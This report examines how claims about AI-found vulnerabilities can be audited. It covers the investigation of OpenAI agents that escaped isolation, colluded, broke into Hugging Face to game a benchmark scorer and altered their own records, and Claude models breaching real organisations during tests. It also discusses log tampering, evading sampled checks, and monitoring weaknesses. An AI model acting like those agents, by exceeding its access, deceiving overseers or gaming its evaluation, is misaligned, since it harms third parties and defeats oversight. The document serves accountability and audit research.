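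A firm might reproduce 92 of 100 reports. The maintainers might then find that 10 of the 92 were already known, 25 fall outside the project's security policy and 20 are ordinary bugs, and accept the remaining 37 as new vulnerabilities. The firm would report a true-positive rate of 92 percent and the maintainers would report 37 percent, even though they agree on the facts.

In real reports, too, the accuracy rate depends on which findings count as valid. *Anthropic выпустила ИИ-сканер уязвимостей для открытого кода* (2026), a Russian article on the launch of OSS Scanner, describes Anthropic's check of 97 serious findings from 48 projects. It reports that 88 percent met Anthropic's standard for coordinated disclosure, most of the others duplicated known problems, and one was a false alarm. The rate is 88 percent if only findings fit for disclosure count, and could be as high as 99 percent if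 duplicates count too. At wolfSSL, Todd Ouska found two false reports among 74, but only five had received CVE numbers. curl's verdicts in November also included real bugs that were not accepted as vulnerabilities.

VulnCheck cited an early, incomplete tally of the curl verdicts as another reason to doubt Anthropic's true-positive rate. But Kovacs (2026) reported in *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers* that OSS Scanner sends maintainers findings that nobody has reviewed. The curl results are evidence about unreviewed reports and curl's standards, and do not test the firms' accuracy.

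Severity ratings differ for similar reasons. In September, Garrity compared ratings for findings that both Claude and a maintainer had assessed. Claude rated 91.5 percent of them high or critical, while the maintainers gave 51.3 percent those ratings. Anthropic attributes the gap to projects having their own severity rules, which Claude does not see when it rates a finding. Garrity suspected that the model was making a generic judgement without expert instructions. He could not test this because the ledger leaves out the component scores of CVSS, the standard system for rating severity from 0 to 10. Those scores would show, for instance, whether Claude had assumed that an attacker needs no password when the maintainer knew otherwise.

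The comparison covers only a small and possibly unusual group of findings. Maintainers normally give a rating when they publish an advisory, so findings they ignored or dismissed are mostly missing. Maintainers can also underrate a flaw, as Red Hat's higher rating of the curl flaw suggests. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* commits the company to generally accepting the maintainer's rating when the two disagree.

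The firms appear to agree with Claude much more often than maintainers do. In November, Anthropic compared the firms' severity ratings with Claude's for 1,868 ledger entries and found that 88 percent matched exactly. Of the 1,430 findings that Claude had rated high or critical, the firms also rated 1,373 (96 percent) high or critical. In May, reviewers had done so for only 69 percent of the serious candidates they judged real. Claude may have become better at rating severity, but the way findings enter the ledger could also explain much of the change. The ledger covers only findings that Anthropic has reported or plans to report, and Anthropic prioritizes the most serious, so findings that a firm downgraded are less likely to be included.

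### The case for withholding details

In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) found it strange that maintainers had patched so few of the flaws. "There’s something fishy about the data that I don’t understand," he wrote. He called it a big problem that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without releasing details. He also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. One reader objected that he could not know this without the unreleased data.

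In its May update, two weeks before Schneier's post, Anthropic wrote that it could not yet describe its partners' findings fully without putting users at risk, and promised much more detail once patches were widely installed. That risk is a good reason to withhold details of how to attack programs that people are still running unpatched. But it doesn't justify withholding how Anthropic chose findings for review, how it pays the firms, or how often maintainers overruled them, because attackers could not use that information. Publishing it would answer most of the questions about the May figures.

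Secrecy also protects users less when other people can find the same flaws. On 16 November, Anthropic wrote in *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) that it was seeing flaws rediscovered more often as models improved, and that it no longer expected a flaw to stay private for 90 days. For flaws it reports from January 2027, it will cut its disclosure deadline to 30 days if the severity is high or critical and 45 days otherwise. After a patch, it will wait 30 days before publishing full details. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for unknown flaws, will not move to a 30-day deadline until January 2028, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs* (2026).

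Shorter deadlines will give auditors evidence sooner only if Anthropic keeps to them. In the same announcement, Anthropic acknowledged that some high- and critical-severity findings were already past the 90-day deadline and still unpublished, and it gave the affected maintainers another 30 days. The new policy also excludes findings that no human has reviewed, such as those from OSS Scanner, so outsiders may have to depend on projects like curl that publish their own verdicts on these reports.

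## What the record of a run can reveal

The published log of the May curl scan came without a transcript. Transcripts can show an auditor what instructions the model had, what it tried and gave up on, and whether a person redirected it. But the auditor first has to confirm that the transcripts are complete and accurate, and then find a way to read them.

The most detailed public example is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), which uses OpenAI's records to reconstruct an attack in July 2026. OpenAI was running the exploit-writing benchmark ExploitGym when about 1,200 agents, each working on its own task, found a way to exchange messages, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them. About 700 of them then took part in breaking into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

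### The terms of the investigation

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI systems. Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, another nonprofit. OpenAI had asked the two organisations for the analysis, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). On 29 July they agreed on seven questions:

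- which models took part, and whether OpenAI had meant them for production;
- what instructions the agents had received;
- what the agents did, and in what order;
- how they reasoned, and how their reasoning changed;
- whether they tried to conceal their actions;
- whether separate copies of a model collaborated, and how;
- whether ExploitGym itself had contributed to the behaviour, which OpenAI asked them to add.

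The investigation's scope did not include whether the attack belonged to a wider pattern, how training had produced the behaviour, how far the security breach extended, or whether OpenAI's own inquiry and planned repairs were adequate. OpenAI also set the date range, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the records the investigators saw were from 7 July or later.

The watchdogs spent six days on OpenAI's premises over three visits. They could study the agents' logs only there, according to *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, a New York Times report reprinted in The Indian Express. They also interviewed nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They could not search the company's systems themselves, so they had to ask for each dataset.

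OpenAI did not pay the auditors but gave them free credits for its models. They estimate that they used about $400,000 worth, mostly to have GPT-5.6 Sol read the transcripts. That is roughly $300 per transcript, a cost that would be a serious obstacle for an auditor without the developer's help.

GPT-5.6 Sol powered about 5 percent of the agents in the attack. The rest ran on an unreleased research model, which the investigators could not query. OpenAI told them that it had deactivated and encrypted this model after the incident and that its own researchers could not use it either. The investigators could therefore read what the model had written but could not test their explanations of it. For example, they could not give the model the same task without messages from other agents and see whether it still looked for a way to cheat.

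OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the report, apart from a general description of its scope and terms. The investigators' private version had more than a hundred verbatim passages of the agents' written reasoning. OpenAI allowed thirty in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others. At the top of the report, they stated that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing else that was important to their conclusions. A statement like this can warn readers that something important is missing without revealing it. OpenAI also commented on drafts three times, and in response the investigators corrected errors and changed the emphasis and tone.

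Before the investigation, METR published a proposal for how outsiders should examine serious incidents. The table compares that proposal, as described in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, with what the investigators got.

| | METR's proposal | The OpenAI investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol for analysis; no use of the main model |
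| Transcripts | Complete transcripts, or the environments needed to reconstruct the incident | About 1,300 transcripts, some with gaps |
| Staff | Interviews | Nine researchers |
| Training data | Searches for similar behaviour during training | Out of scope |
| Time | Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days on the premises |

METR had also proposed narrower initial investigations that could establish basic facts more quickly, and this one is closer to that description.

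### Testing whether the record was complete

At the end of July, OpenAI gave the investigators about 80 transcripts and 150,000 entries from the message board where the agents had left notes for one another. When the investigators asked for more, OpenAI added about 200 transcripts and a full copy of the board, with 1.2 million entries. Most entries were fragments of files that agents had split up to send, and the investigators concluded that the board contained more than 70,000 separate messages and files.

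OpenAI had chosen these first 285 or so transcripts by searching for signs of the break-in, such as mentions of Hugging Face's systems. Even an honest search like this can mislead, because it probably favours agents that attacked over agents that planned, recruited others or declined to join.

The investigators used the board to measure what was missing. An agent had written each message, so a complete set of transcripts should contain the action that posted it. During their visit of 5 and 6 August, they drew 100 messages at random, leaving out files, and tried to trace each one to the agent that wrote it. Fifteen of the messages were about the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators traced only three of those.

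Three out of fifteen gives a 95 percent Wilson interval of about 7 to 45 percent, but even this small sample was enough to show that most of the relevant activity was probably missing. OpenAI then repeated the test with 2,000 messages, narrowed them to about 300 that were clearly about the attack, and traced a quarter of those to the same transcripts. The true share was probably slightly higher, because the search missed some matches.

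OpenAI invited the investigators back for 15 and 16 August and gave them 1,196 transcripts, some of which they already had. The selection rule this time was simply to include ExploitGym transcripts from 7 to 13 July that contained the message board's address. An auditor can check such a rule for cases it would miss, which is much harder when the developer has searched for a long list of suspicious signs.

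Using about 1,300 transcripts in total, the investigators tried to trace another 100 messages. They found the exact action behind 93 messages and only the probable author of six. They could not find an author for the last one. Some gaps arose because transcripts ended early, and others because OpenAI's system had reset an agent's working environment and wiped the most recent part of its record.

Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents in their set were responsible for "well over 95%" of the board's activity, and that the transcripts captured a bit over 90 percent of it. The samples support slightly weaker claims. If 99 of 100 messages have a known author, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 94.6 to 99.8 percent. If 93 of 100 have a known action, it runs from about 86 to 97 percent. A separate estimate, based on how often the resets happened, suggested that they had erased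 3 to 4 percent of the agents' activity, which is consistent with the tracing.

The tracing measures how many messages the transcripts cover, so it provides little evidence about agents that seldom posted. If 100 agents had each written one message, their messages would make up less than 0.2 percent of the board, and a random sample of 100 messages would most likely include none of them. The selection rule should have caught these agents, but the sample cannot confirm that it did.

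The tracing also does not cover agents that communicated elsewhere. The investigators found that some agents had passed files through outside services, though their scans suggested that this was a small minority of the relevant communication. OpenAI supplied the board and the transcripts. It attested that it had not redacted the transcripts, and the investigators saw no sign of redaction, but they had no direct access to the systems the data came from.

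The investigators had to check the order of events separately, because the transcripts gave approximate times only for the start and end of each run. They looked for moments when an agent happened to see the real time, for instance in a reply from a website, and estimated the times in between. To test their estimates, they hid known times one by one and tried to predict them. In about 139,000 trials, the median error was 12 seconds and 99.8 percent of the predictions were within five minutes, though the worst was about nine hours off. OpenAI also looked up the exact times of 20 actions, which matched the estimates to within a few minutes.

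Even a complete transcript is not proof by itself, because some of the agents under study had altered parts of their own records. This happened in about 7 percent of the transcripts. METR has since argued that developers should protect their logging tools as security-critical infrastructure.

There is also some doubt about the copy of the message board. OpenAI made it on 20 July, and by 19 July agents had gained administrator rights over the system that stored the board. The investigators thought it unlikely that anyone had changed the messages in a way that mattered, but they could not rule it out because the transcripts from those days were outside the agreed period. OpenAI's limit on the dates therefore also made it harder to verify the evidence from within that period.

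Access to the fuller set changed the investigators' conclusions. After the July visit, they wrote in their draft that they could not draw confident conclusions. Only in mid-August did they learn that a recurring word in the messages, which they had thought was the name of a project phase, was the name of an agent, usually one that had assigned hundreds of tasks to others. They also first discovered the altered records during the August visit. If OpenAI had kept to the two days it originally planned, the public would have received a much less certain account that left out some of the most serious findings.

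### AI analysts and their mistakes

People could not have read this material in the time available. Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens. One with 3 million tokens would contain over 2 million words and take about 150 hours to read at normal speed. If all 1,300 were that long, one person would need about a century of full-time work to read them.

The investigators therefore delegated most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which often directed further agents. They ran twelve searches across the full set, each for one type of behaviour, such as deceiving people or helping other agents. The model explained what was happening in each relevant entry and rated the entry's importance from 1 to 5. Other agents then read the highest-rated entries and a random selection, and wrote up their conclusions. The investigators spot-checked this work and read selected passages themselves.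 But the agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, and for some searches nobody had time to read much of it.

They caught several kinds of error:

- In an early draft of a chart, an analyst left out a large amount of data, and the investigators did not notice for some time.
- Another analyst reported differences between two sets of transcripts that did not exist.
- An early search for deception missed the altered records. A later search designed to find them turned up 96 cases but overlooked others that the investigators already knew about, so the 7 percent figure is probably too low.
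- A search for agents that had considered alerting a human returned ten results, of which only three to six were real.

GPT-5.6 Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under a harmless-sounding description. The analyst's write-up did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked a second analyst to review it, that analyst suggested the first might have exaggerated the problem, partly because other agents on the message board had approved the submission. Wijk told The Indian Express that the AI analysis was "very credulous". Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes a post on X in which Greenblatt wrote that the analysis was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand.

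If an analyst misses cases at random, the counts come out too low, but the overall picture may still be accurate. A bias in favour of the agents is worse, because the investigators chose many of their examples from what the analysts had recommended. The investigators acknowledged that their impressions might be too charitable, or might exaggerate how impressive and well coordinated the agents had been.

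There was also a conflict of interest, because the investigators used a model to study an attack in which other copies of it had taken part. They did not notice the model lying to them, but were not confident that they would have. Using another developer's model would have reduced this risk, but OpenAI would have had to either let a competitor's system process its confidential records or run a freely downloadable model on its own machines.

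OpenAI's safeguards against hacking also interfered with the analysis until the company switched them off for the investigators, who called this step crucial. An auditor with ordinary access might find that a model refuses to read an attack transcript, for the same reasons models refuse some legitimate work by defenders.

Wijk and colleagues believed that a careful human with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but that without AI they could not have done a similar investigation in the time they had. Their main numbers are credible because several come from simple searches or from a sampling test that OpenAI repeated. Claims about how common a motive or attitude was are less credible because they depend on the analysts' judgement.

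### What the transcripts added

OpenAI had initially reported that its agents broke into Hugging Face to steal solutions to the benchmark, according to The Decoder. The investigators concluded instead that many agents already believed their tasks were impossible and were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could trick it. Hugging Face had counted about 17,600 actions by the intruders in its own forensic analysis, but a victim's logs are a poor guide to an attacker's motives.

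This conclusion rests partly on an AI analyst's classification of the reasoning of 100 agents that had joined the attack in its busiest hour. The analyst found that 97 sought information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 sought solutions or other agents' transcripts. It judged the scorer to be the main goal for about 60 percent and solutions or transcripts for about 30 percent. The investigators had no time to check these labels closely, and thought the two goals were often hard to separate. OpenAI's first account was therefore incomplete, though it had some support in the evidence.

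The transcripts also showed that many agents recognized the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, though this rarely stopped them. One declined to take part, and none tried to alert a human. An auditor could not have learned any of this from the outcome of the runs.

The benchmark was part of the cause. An estimated 30 to 40 percent of ExploitGym's target programs cannot be exploited through the flaw that the model has to use, though the benchmark's designers did not intend this. The agents that looked for ways to cheat were usually those with impossible tasks. The defect also affects how to read the scores. If the same share of the 898 tasks is impossible, the 157 that Mythos Preview solved would be about 25 to 29 percent of the solvable tasks, instead of 17.5 percent of the total. The ranking of the models would stay the same.

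A transcript of the curl scan could show how much of that work a person did. A single session would be far easier to audit than 1,300 long transcripts, and a maintainer might be able to read the important parts without help from an AI.

### The dispute over independence

The critics' main complaint is that OpenAI decided what the investigators could look at. Buck Shlegeris told The Indian Express that the report covered only a small part of what had happened, "and arguably not even the most important parts". He is the chief executive of Redwood Research, where Greenblatt works, so he had no obvious reason to belittle the report. He thinks the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure probably reveals more about how serious the incident was and whether the company is fixing the causes.

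Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI employee who is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, objected that AI companies ignore safety practices established in other industries. OpenAI cited intellectual property as the reason for many of its redactions, but assessors get access to nuclear and aircraft systems even though their makers also have intellectual property to protect.

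METR's defence is in its report, which appeared before these criticisms. The investigators emphasised that OpenAI had shared more than a thousand unredacted transcripts and had let them process data at an unusually high rate. They called the exercise "an excellent precedent" for independent investigation of such incidents. OpenAI's spokesperson also called it an important precedent and said the company would use what it had learned to support future investigations better. Platformer added that OpenAI had not been required to make this much detail public.

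In a footnote, however, the investigators acknowledged that METR depends on good relationships with AI companies. They knew that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again, and this influenced some of their drafting, editing and redaction decisions, though they stood by their substantive conclusions. This admission supports the critics more than the redactions do, because the investigators told readers whether the redactions were important, but outsiders cannot see which sentences they softened.

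OpenAI's behaviour during the investigation counts in its favour. It could have published after the planned two days, but it brought the investigators back twice, repeated a test that made its own first selection look inadequate, and then supplied a much better selection. The report also includes much that embarrasses the company. The investigators seem to have been free to reach their own conclusions within the scope OpenAI allowed. They could not extend that scope when the evidence pointed outside it, as happened with the question of whether agents had tampered with the message board after 13 July.

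OpenAI's own report, the *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, covered the whole two months of activity in less depth. According to the report, outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, helped validate key findings. METR and Redwood did not check the report and had not seen it before publication, so their work should not be cited as confirming OpenAI's account of the weeks they did not study.

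### Breaches during tests with an outside partner

OpenAI held the logs of the July attack, but took at least a week after the first problematic behaviour to discover that its own models were responsible. By then, Hugging Face had contacted the FBI. Agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May. A METR employee and a Redwood employee have since spent three weeks testing OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents, and found several new weaknesses.

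OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review transcripts of its own cybersecurity tests, starting on 23 July. Anthropic stopped all such tests that day after finding signs that Claude might have reached the internet. By the next day it had identified three incidents in which Claude models had broken into the systems of real organisations.

Anthropic had set up the tests with Irregular, a company that evaluates the security of AI systems. The prompts described a simulation without internet access, but because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, Claude did have access. Claude therefore treated real systems as part of the exercise. A written description of a test can be wrong even when everyone involved believes it, and an auditor who had read only the prompts would have concluded that the tests were isolated.

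Anthropic had the transcripts and carried out the review with Irregular, which also began its own investigation. On 27 July, Anthropic formally notified Irregular of the incidents and tried to contact the three organisations. It reached two of them, and neither had noticed the intrusion. Anthropic announced the incidents itself on 30 July, as PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026) reported.

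The earliest incidents dated from April, according to State of AI's *Anthropic Says Claude Models Breached Three Organizations During Cybersecurity Tests* (2026), so Anthropic didn't find them for at least 12 weeks. If the company had deleted these transcripts after 30 days, as it normally does with customer traffic on its Mythos-class models, the evidence from April would have been gone by the end of May.

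Spot checks would probably have missed the three incidents. Anthropic wrote that it had reviewed 141,006 runs and that the incidents involved six of them (quoted in Willison, 2026). A random sample of 1,000 transcripts would have had about a 4 percent chance of including at least one of the six, and a 95 percent chance would have required a sample of about 55,000. A search of all the runs for internet access found every known case within two days. Since the records were there and the search was quick, the long delay seems to have happened because nobody was looking for internet access.

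METR is also investigating Anthropic's incidents, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* pointed out that this investigation is separate from the report METR published in November on how Anthropic uses AI in its own research.

Other developers have had similar problems. Meta has reported unauthorised actions by its agents, on a smaller scale than those by OpenAI's. In May, two months before the attack on Hugging Face, METR documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, including escapes from test environments and attempts to hide what they had done. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI contributed internal models and non-public information to METR's study.

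Outsiders still cannot tell how common such breaches are, because they mostly learn about the ones developers choose to report. Suhas Subramanyam, a Democrat in the US House of Representatives, said he believed the OpenAI incident was unprecedented but could not be sure while reporting remained voluntary. He wants Congress to make reporting mandatory.

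## How an autonomous run could be made auditable

Investigators of the July attack spent much of their time working out which transcripts were missing and when each action happened. An operator who expects an audit can avoid most of that work by deciding before the run what to record and who will hold copies. Proving which model wrote the outputs is harder, and researchers have so far tested methods for this mainly on models that anyone can download.

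### What the record should contain

In 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of government AI institutes, completed its first guidance for external evaluators. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* recommends keeping full logs of what the model received, what it produced and how it interacted with its environment. It warns that the logs may be impossible to interpret later without the settings and the version of the test code. The guidance leaves out most of the problems specific to autonomous agents, which the members plan to address next, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

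Most of its advice also applies to source code scans. The table adapts that advice and adds a few items that these scans need.

| Part of the record | What to keep | What an auditor can check with it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Exact snapshot, provider, settings, and which safeguards were on | Whether the result applies to the model in the headline |
| Target | The commit (exact version) of the code and the build options | Which flaws were present, including those the run missed |
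| Harness | Code version, every prompt, tools and network permissions | Whether the instructions gave away the answer |
| Budget | Tokens, money and time, with the limits set beforehand | Whether a short list reflects a short search |
| Attempts | Every run, including crashes, refusals and abandoned runs | Whether the operator published only the best one |
| Candidates | Every suspected flaw, with the reason for any rejection | Whether filtering removed real flaws |
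| People | Every human instruction, correction and choice, with its time | How much of the work the model did alone |
| Transcript | Outputs, tool calls, tool results and any written reasoning | Whether the other entries match what happened |

The published report of the May curl scan described only the target in full. The guidance also recommends labelling each run as debugging, development or final testing. If the operator adds these labels only after the runs, they can label a disappointing final test as debugging.

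Transcripts take little storage space, since three million tokens is about 12 megabytes of text at four characters per token. Setting up the logging takes more effort, although existing test software such as Inspect and Moonshot already does much of that work. An auditor can use a complete record to reconstruct what an honest operator did, but a dishonest operator can still invent or remove entries.

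### A plan made before the run

Suppose each run has a 20 percent chance of producing an impressive result. An operator who makes five independent runs has a 67 percent chance of getting at least one, and can present it as the only real test.

Preregistration makes this harder. Before collecting any data, the testers agree on what they want to find out and how. According to the network's guidance, AI testers should document and approve the experiments, and even draft the report of the results, before they start setting up the model. For a code scan, the plan would specify the commit, the harness version, the budget, the number of runs, the stopping rule and the standard for a finding. The operator could still try other things, but readers would know which results came from the plan.

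The guidance also warns against developing prompts on the same material used for the final test. It suggests tuning on 70 to 80 percent of the test items and saving the rest for the reported test. An operator scanning curl could tune the harness on a different project and stop changing it before the scan. Otherwise the harness might do well on curl only because its author had already learned where curl's flaws tend to be.

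Writing a plan before the run takes some preparation time but no special technology. An operator could still do a secret trial run first and write the plan to fit its results. The developer's server logs would show the earlier traffic, but someone would have to check them before the developer deletes them.

### Logs that nobody can quietly rewrite

Some agents in the July attack altered their own records, so the log should be on a machine that the tested agent can't change. Every model call and tool call could go through a separate gateway that logs it and gives the agent no way to delete entries. The operator would still control the gateway and could edit the log later.

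A hash chain exposes such edits. It uses a hash function H, the kind that produced Anthropic's fingerprints of unpublished findings. If the function is secure, nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same fingerprint. The log starts from an agreed value h_0. Each new entry e_i then gets the fingerprint

h_i = H(h_(i-1) || e_i)

where || means joining the two texts. Because each fingerprint includes the one before it, it depends on every earlier entry.

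Suppose a run has 5,000 entries, and the operator sends h_5000 to curl's maintainers when it ends. Entry 1,200 records a person telling the model to look at a particular function. If the operator later removes that instruction, h_1200 changes, which changes h_1201, and so on to the end. Anyone who recalculates the chain from the edited log will get a different final value from the one the maintainers hold.

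This works only because an outsider holds a copy. An operator who holds the only copy of the fingerprints can change an entry, recompute the rest in seconds, and present a chain with no visible fault. The operator can also rewrite anything until they send the outsider the first fingerprint. Sending the latest one every ten minutes would leave only ten minutes for undetectable changes.

The chain cannot expose an entry that was false when the operator wrote it. If a person chose the function and the operator recorded that the model chose it, every fingerprint will still match. The fingerprints will also match if the operator kept a second, less flattering run in a separate log. To find such problems, an auditor needs another source, such as the developer's server logs or a witness.

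Hash chains take almost no computing power, and programmers already use them every day. Git identifies each commit by a fingerprint that covers the files and the previous commit, so curl's development history is a hash chain.

A plain chain makes it hard to keep part of the log secret, because an auditor checking entry 1,200 against the final value also needs every later entry. A Merkle tree avoids this problem. The operator hashes each entry, combines the resulting fingerprints in pairs, and repeats this until one fingerprint is left. To show that an entry belongs to a log of a million entries, the operator reveals only that entry and about 20 fingerprints.

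### Commitments and Anthropic's fingerprints

Publishing the fingerprint of a text before the text itself is called a commitment. Anthropic's fingerprints of undisclosed Mythos findings are commitments of this kind. They can prove that the company had a description of a flaw by a certain date, but not how it found the flaw. They also don't show that the description is correct, because a false description can be fingerprinted too.

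A fingerprint published only on the company's own website is not reliable evidence of the date, because the company could replace it, so someone else should keep a dated copy. The hidden text also has to be hard to guess. If it were only "curl, high severity", an outsider could uncover it by hashing the same phrase with the name of each well-known project until one matched. The usual solution is to add a long random string to the text before hashing it and reveal that string later.

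A tester could also disclose results selectively, by publishing the fingerprints of 1,000 guesses and later revealing only the ten that turned out to be right. A public ledger makes this visible if it keeps every entry and the tester eventually reveals them all, including those withdrawn before publication. In Anthropic's ledger, those withdrawn entries stay hidden.

Anthropic could connect a finding to a run by also committing to the transcript at the time. Once it released both, readers could see how the model reached the finding. Any remaining doubt would be about whether the transcript was genuine.

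### Checking a random sample

An auditor who does not have time to check every record in a log can use a random sample to estimate an upper limit on the share that are bad. If 1 percent of the records are bad, the chance that 300 randomly chosen records are all good is 0.99^300, or about 5 percent. An auditor who finds nothing wrong in such a sample can therefore be 95 percent confident that at most about 1 percent of the log is bad.

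That assumes the auditor recognises a bad record when they see it. Sampling is also a weak safeguard against rare events. A single hidden instruction could invalidate the claim that a model worked alone, but a sample of 300 from 5,000 entries has only a 6 percent chance of including it. For decisive events such as human messages, the auditor should search the whole log, as Anthropic did when it looked for internet access. Sampling is more useful for faults that are likely to recur, such as invented tool results.

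The operator must finish the log before anyone chooses the sample. *Seal, Then Sample* (Lim and Yong, 2026) demonstrated this with a system that divides a model's calculation into chunks. The operator commits to the values that pass between the chunks, and the system then selects some of the chunks for proof. If operators can work out the selection, they can change the commitment slightly and try again until the selection misses the false chunk. Each attempt took 12.5 milliseconds on the small model GPT-2, so an operator would normally need about 1,000 attempts, or 12.5 seconds, to evade a sample that catches fraud 99.9 percent of the time.

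The auditor should therefore base the selection on a random number that does not exist until the operator has handed over the final fingerprint. A public service that publishes random numbers at fixed times can supply one. Lim and Yong add that the operator must register only one version for each request. Otherwise, the operator could register a thousand versions, wait for the random number, and then present the one with the most favorable selection.

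Their largest test also shows how little a small sample can cover. With Llama-2-70B, a model with 70 billion parameters, they checked three random chunks out of 161, plus the two that handle the input and the answer. If one of the 161 chunks were false, the random sample would have a 1.9 percent chance of including it. Raising the chance of catching that same fault to 95 percent would take 160 independent audits.

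### Signed receipts and hardware attestation

Even a perfectly kept log may list the wrong model. The easiest evidence to produce of which model ran would be a receipt that the developer signs for each call, with the name of the snapshot and fingerprints of the prompt and output. This would stop an operator from passing off another model's work as Mythos's. However, *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) points out that the receipt comes from the party whose cheating a customer wants to detect. It gives no protection if the developer substitutes a model or makes a mistake.

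*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) mentions a bug in Anthropic's service that went undetected for weeks. The bug kept the service from choosing the most likely words, and the model sometimes answered English prompts with Thai or Chinese characters. A code scan during those weeks would have made the model look worse than it was, even though the developer would have signed the receipts in good faith.

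In hardware attestation, a chip produces the signature. Some processors can run software in an enclave, an isolated area whose contents the machine's owner can't read or change. The chip computes a hash of the software it loads and signs the hash with a key that never leaves the hardware. An outsider checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the approved software.

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that lets the developer and the auditor keep their secrets from each other. The developer loads an encrypted model into the enclave, and the auditor loads encrypted test code and questions. The enclave runs the test and produces a signed statement that links the result to the fingerprints of the model, the code and the questions. The statement goes into a public log, so users can later check whether the model they are using is the one that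 was tested.

The prototype uses Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, compressed to fit into Amazon's enclaves. The enclaves run on ordinary processors rather than the graphics processors (GPUs) that AI companies normally use. The table gives the measured speeds and costs.

| Setup | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Enclave | 1.84 | $5.80 |
| Same number of processor cores, no enclave | 2.04 | $2.61 |
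| GPU, no enclave, uncompressed model | 202 | $0.12 |

The enclave cost 2.2 times as much as the same cores without one, and about 48 times as much as the GPU. The paper's headline figure, 21.7 times the cost of a GPU, is for ordinary processors outside an enclave. Schnabl and colleagues expect GPUs that support enclaves to bring the overhead down to about five times. They also note that, as of 2025, such enclaves could not extend across the several GPUs that a very large model needs.

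Attestation requires trust in the chip's manufacturer, and researchers have found several ways to attack enclaves. The signed statement also identifies the model only by its fingerprint, so the developer must have published Mythos Preview's fingerprint. For a code scan, the compiler and the test servers would have to run in enclaves too. Otherwise the attestation would cover what the model wrote but not the tool results it responded to.

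Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* announced a joint research paper on tools for protecting its model weights and its users' data. The same kind of hardware could support giving outsiders a signed record of a test, although those aims do not require one.

### Recomputing the model's outputs

An auditor with the model's weights can rerun the model and compare the results. The comparison is inexact because rounding varies slightly with the hardware and the number of requests processed together. In an experiment that Karvonen and colleagues cite, 1,000 runs of the same prompt on one large model produced 80 different answers, even though the model always picked its top-scoring token.

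Their method, Token-DiFR, allows for these differences. A model gives every possible next token a score ℓ. The software then adds random noise g, multiplied by a setting T called temperature, and picks the token with the highest total. The noise comes from a seed, a starting number that produces the same noise every time. An auditor with the weights and the seed can therefore predict nearly every choice. If the auditor's token is v and the recorded token is c, the difference is

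δ = (ℓ_v + T·g_v) − (ℓ_c + T·g_c)

This is zero when the tokens agree, and it grows as the recorded token becomes harder to explain by rounding. The auditor averages δ over many tokens and raises an alarm if the average exceeds a threshold based on honest runs.

Karvonen and colleagues tested the method on three models with 8 to 30 billion parameters, using about a million tokens for each configuration. When the provider was honest, more than 98 percent of tokens matched exactly. The method could distinguish a model compressed to 4 bits from the original almost perfectly within 300 tokens (AUC above 0.999, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing). Smaller changes took more tokens to detect, typically 1,000 to 5,000 for lower precision in the model's working memory. With the largest model, a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 was hard to detect unless the auditor used the same type of hardware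 as the provider.

The provider only has to save the seed. The auditor can feed in the prompt and the answer together, which is typically three to five times faster than generating the answer. Outsiders can already use the method on open models, and Karvonen and colleagues tried it on Llama 3.1 8B as served by several companies. For Mythos, though, only Anthropic or someone it allows to use the weights could run the check.

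Recomputation could also expose edits to the transcript. If an operator deleted a hint from a prompt, the model's recomputed choices after that point would probably stop matching the recorded ones. Recomputation would not expose a false tool result that an operator gave the model during the run, because the recorded replies would be the model's real responses to that result. An auditor can catch the false result by rerunning the tool on the same version of the code.

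A related method, Activation-DiFR, compares compressed records of the model's internal signals and needs only about two tokens to detect 4-bit compression. But it shows only that the model processed the text, not that the model wrote it. An engineer could write up a vulnerability, pass the text through the real Mythos, and get matching records. Checking the tokens is therefore better for testing a claim about who found a flaw, even though it requires more tokens.

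### Zero-knowledge proofs

With a zero-knowledge proof, a developer can show that a known model produced an answer and still keep the weights secret. The developer first publishes a commitment to the weights. It then attaches to each answer a proof that anyone can check on an ordinary computer.

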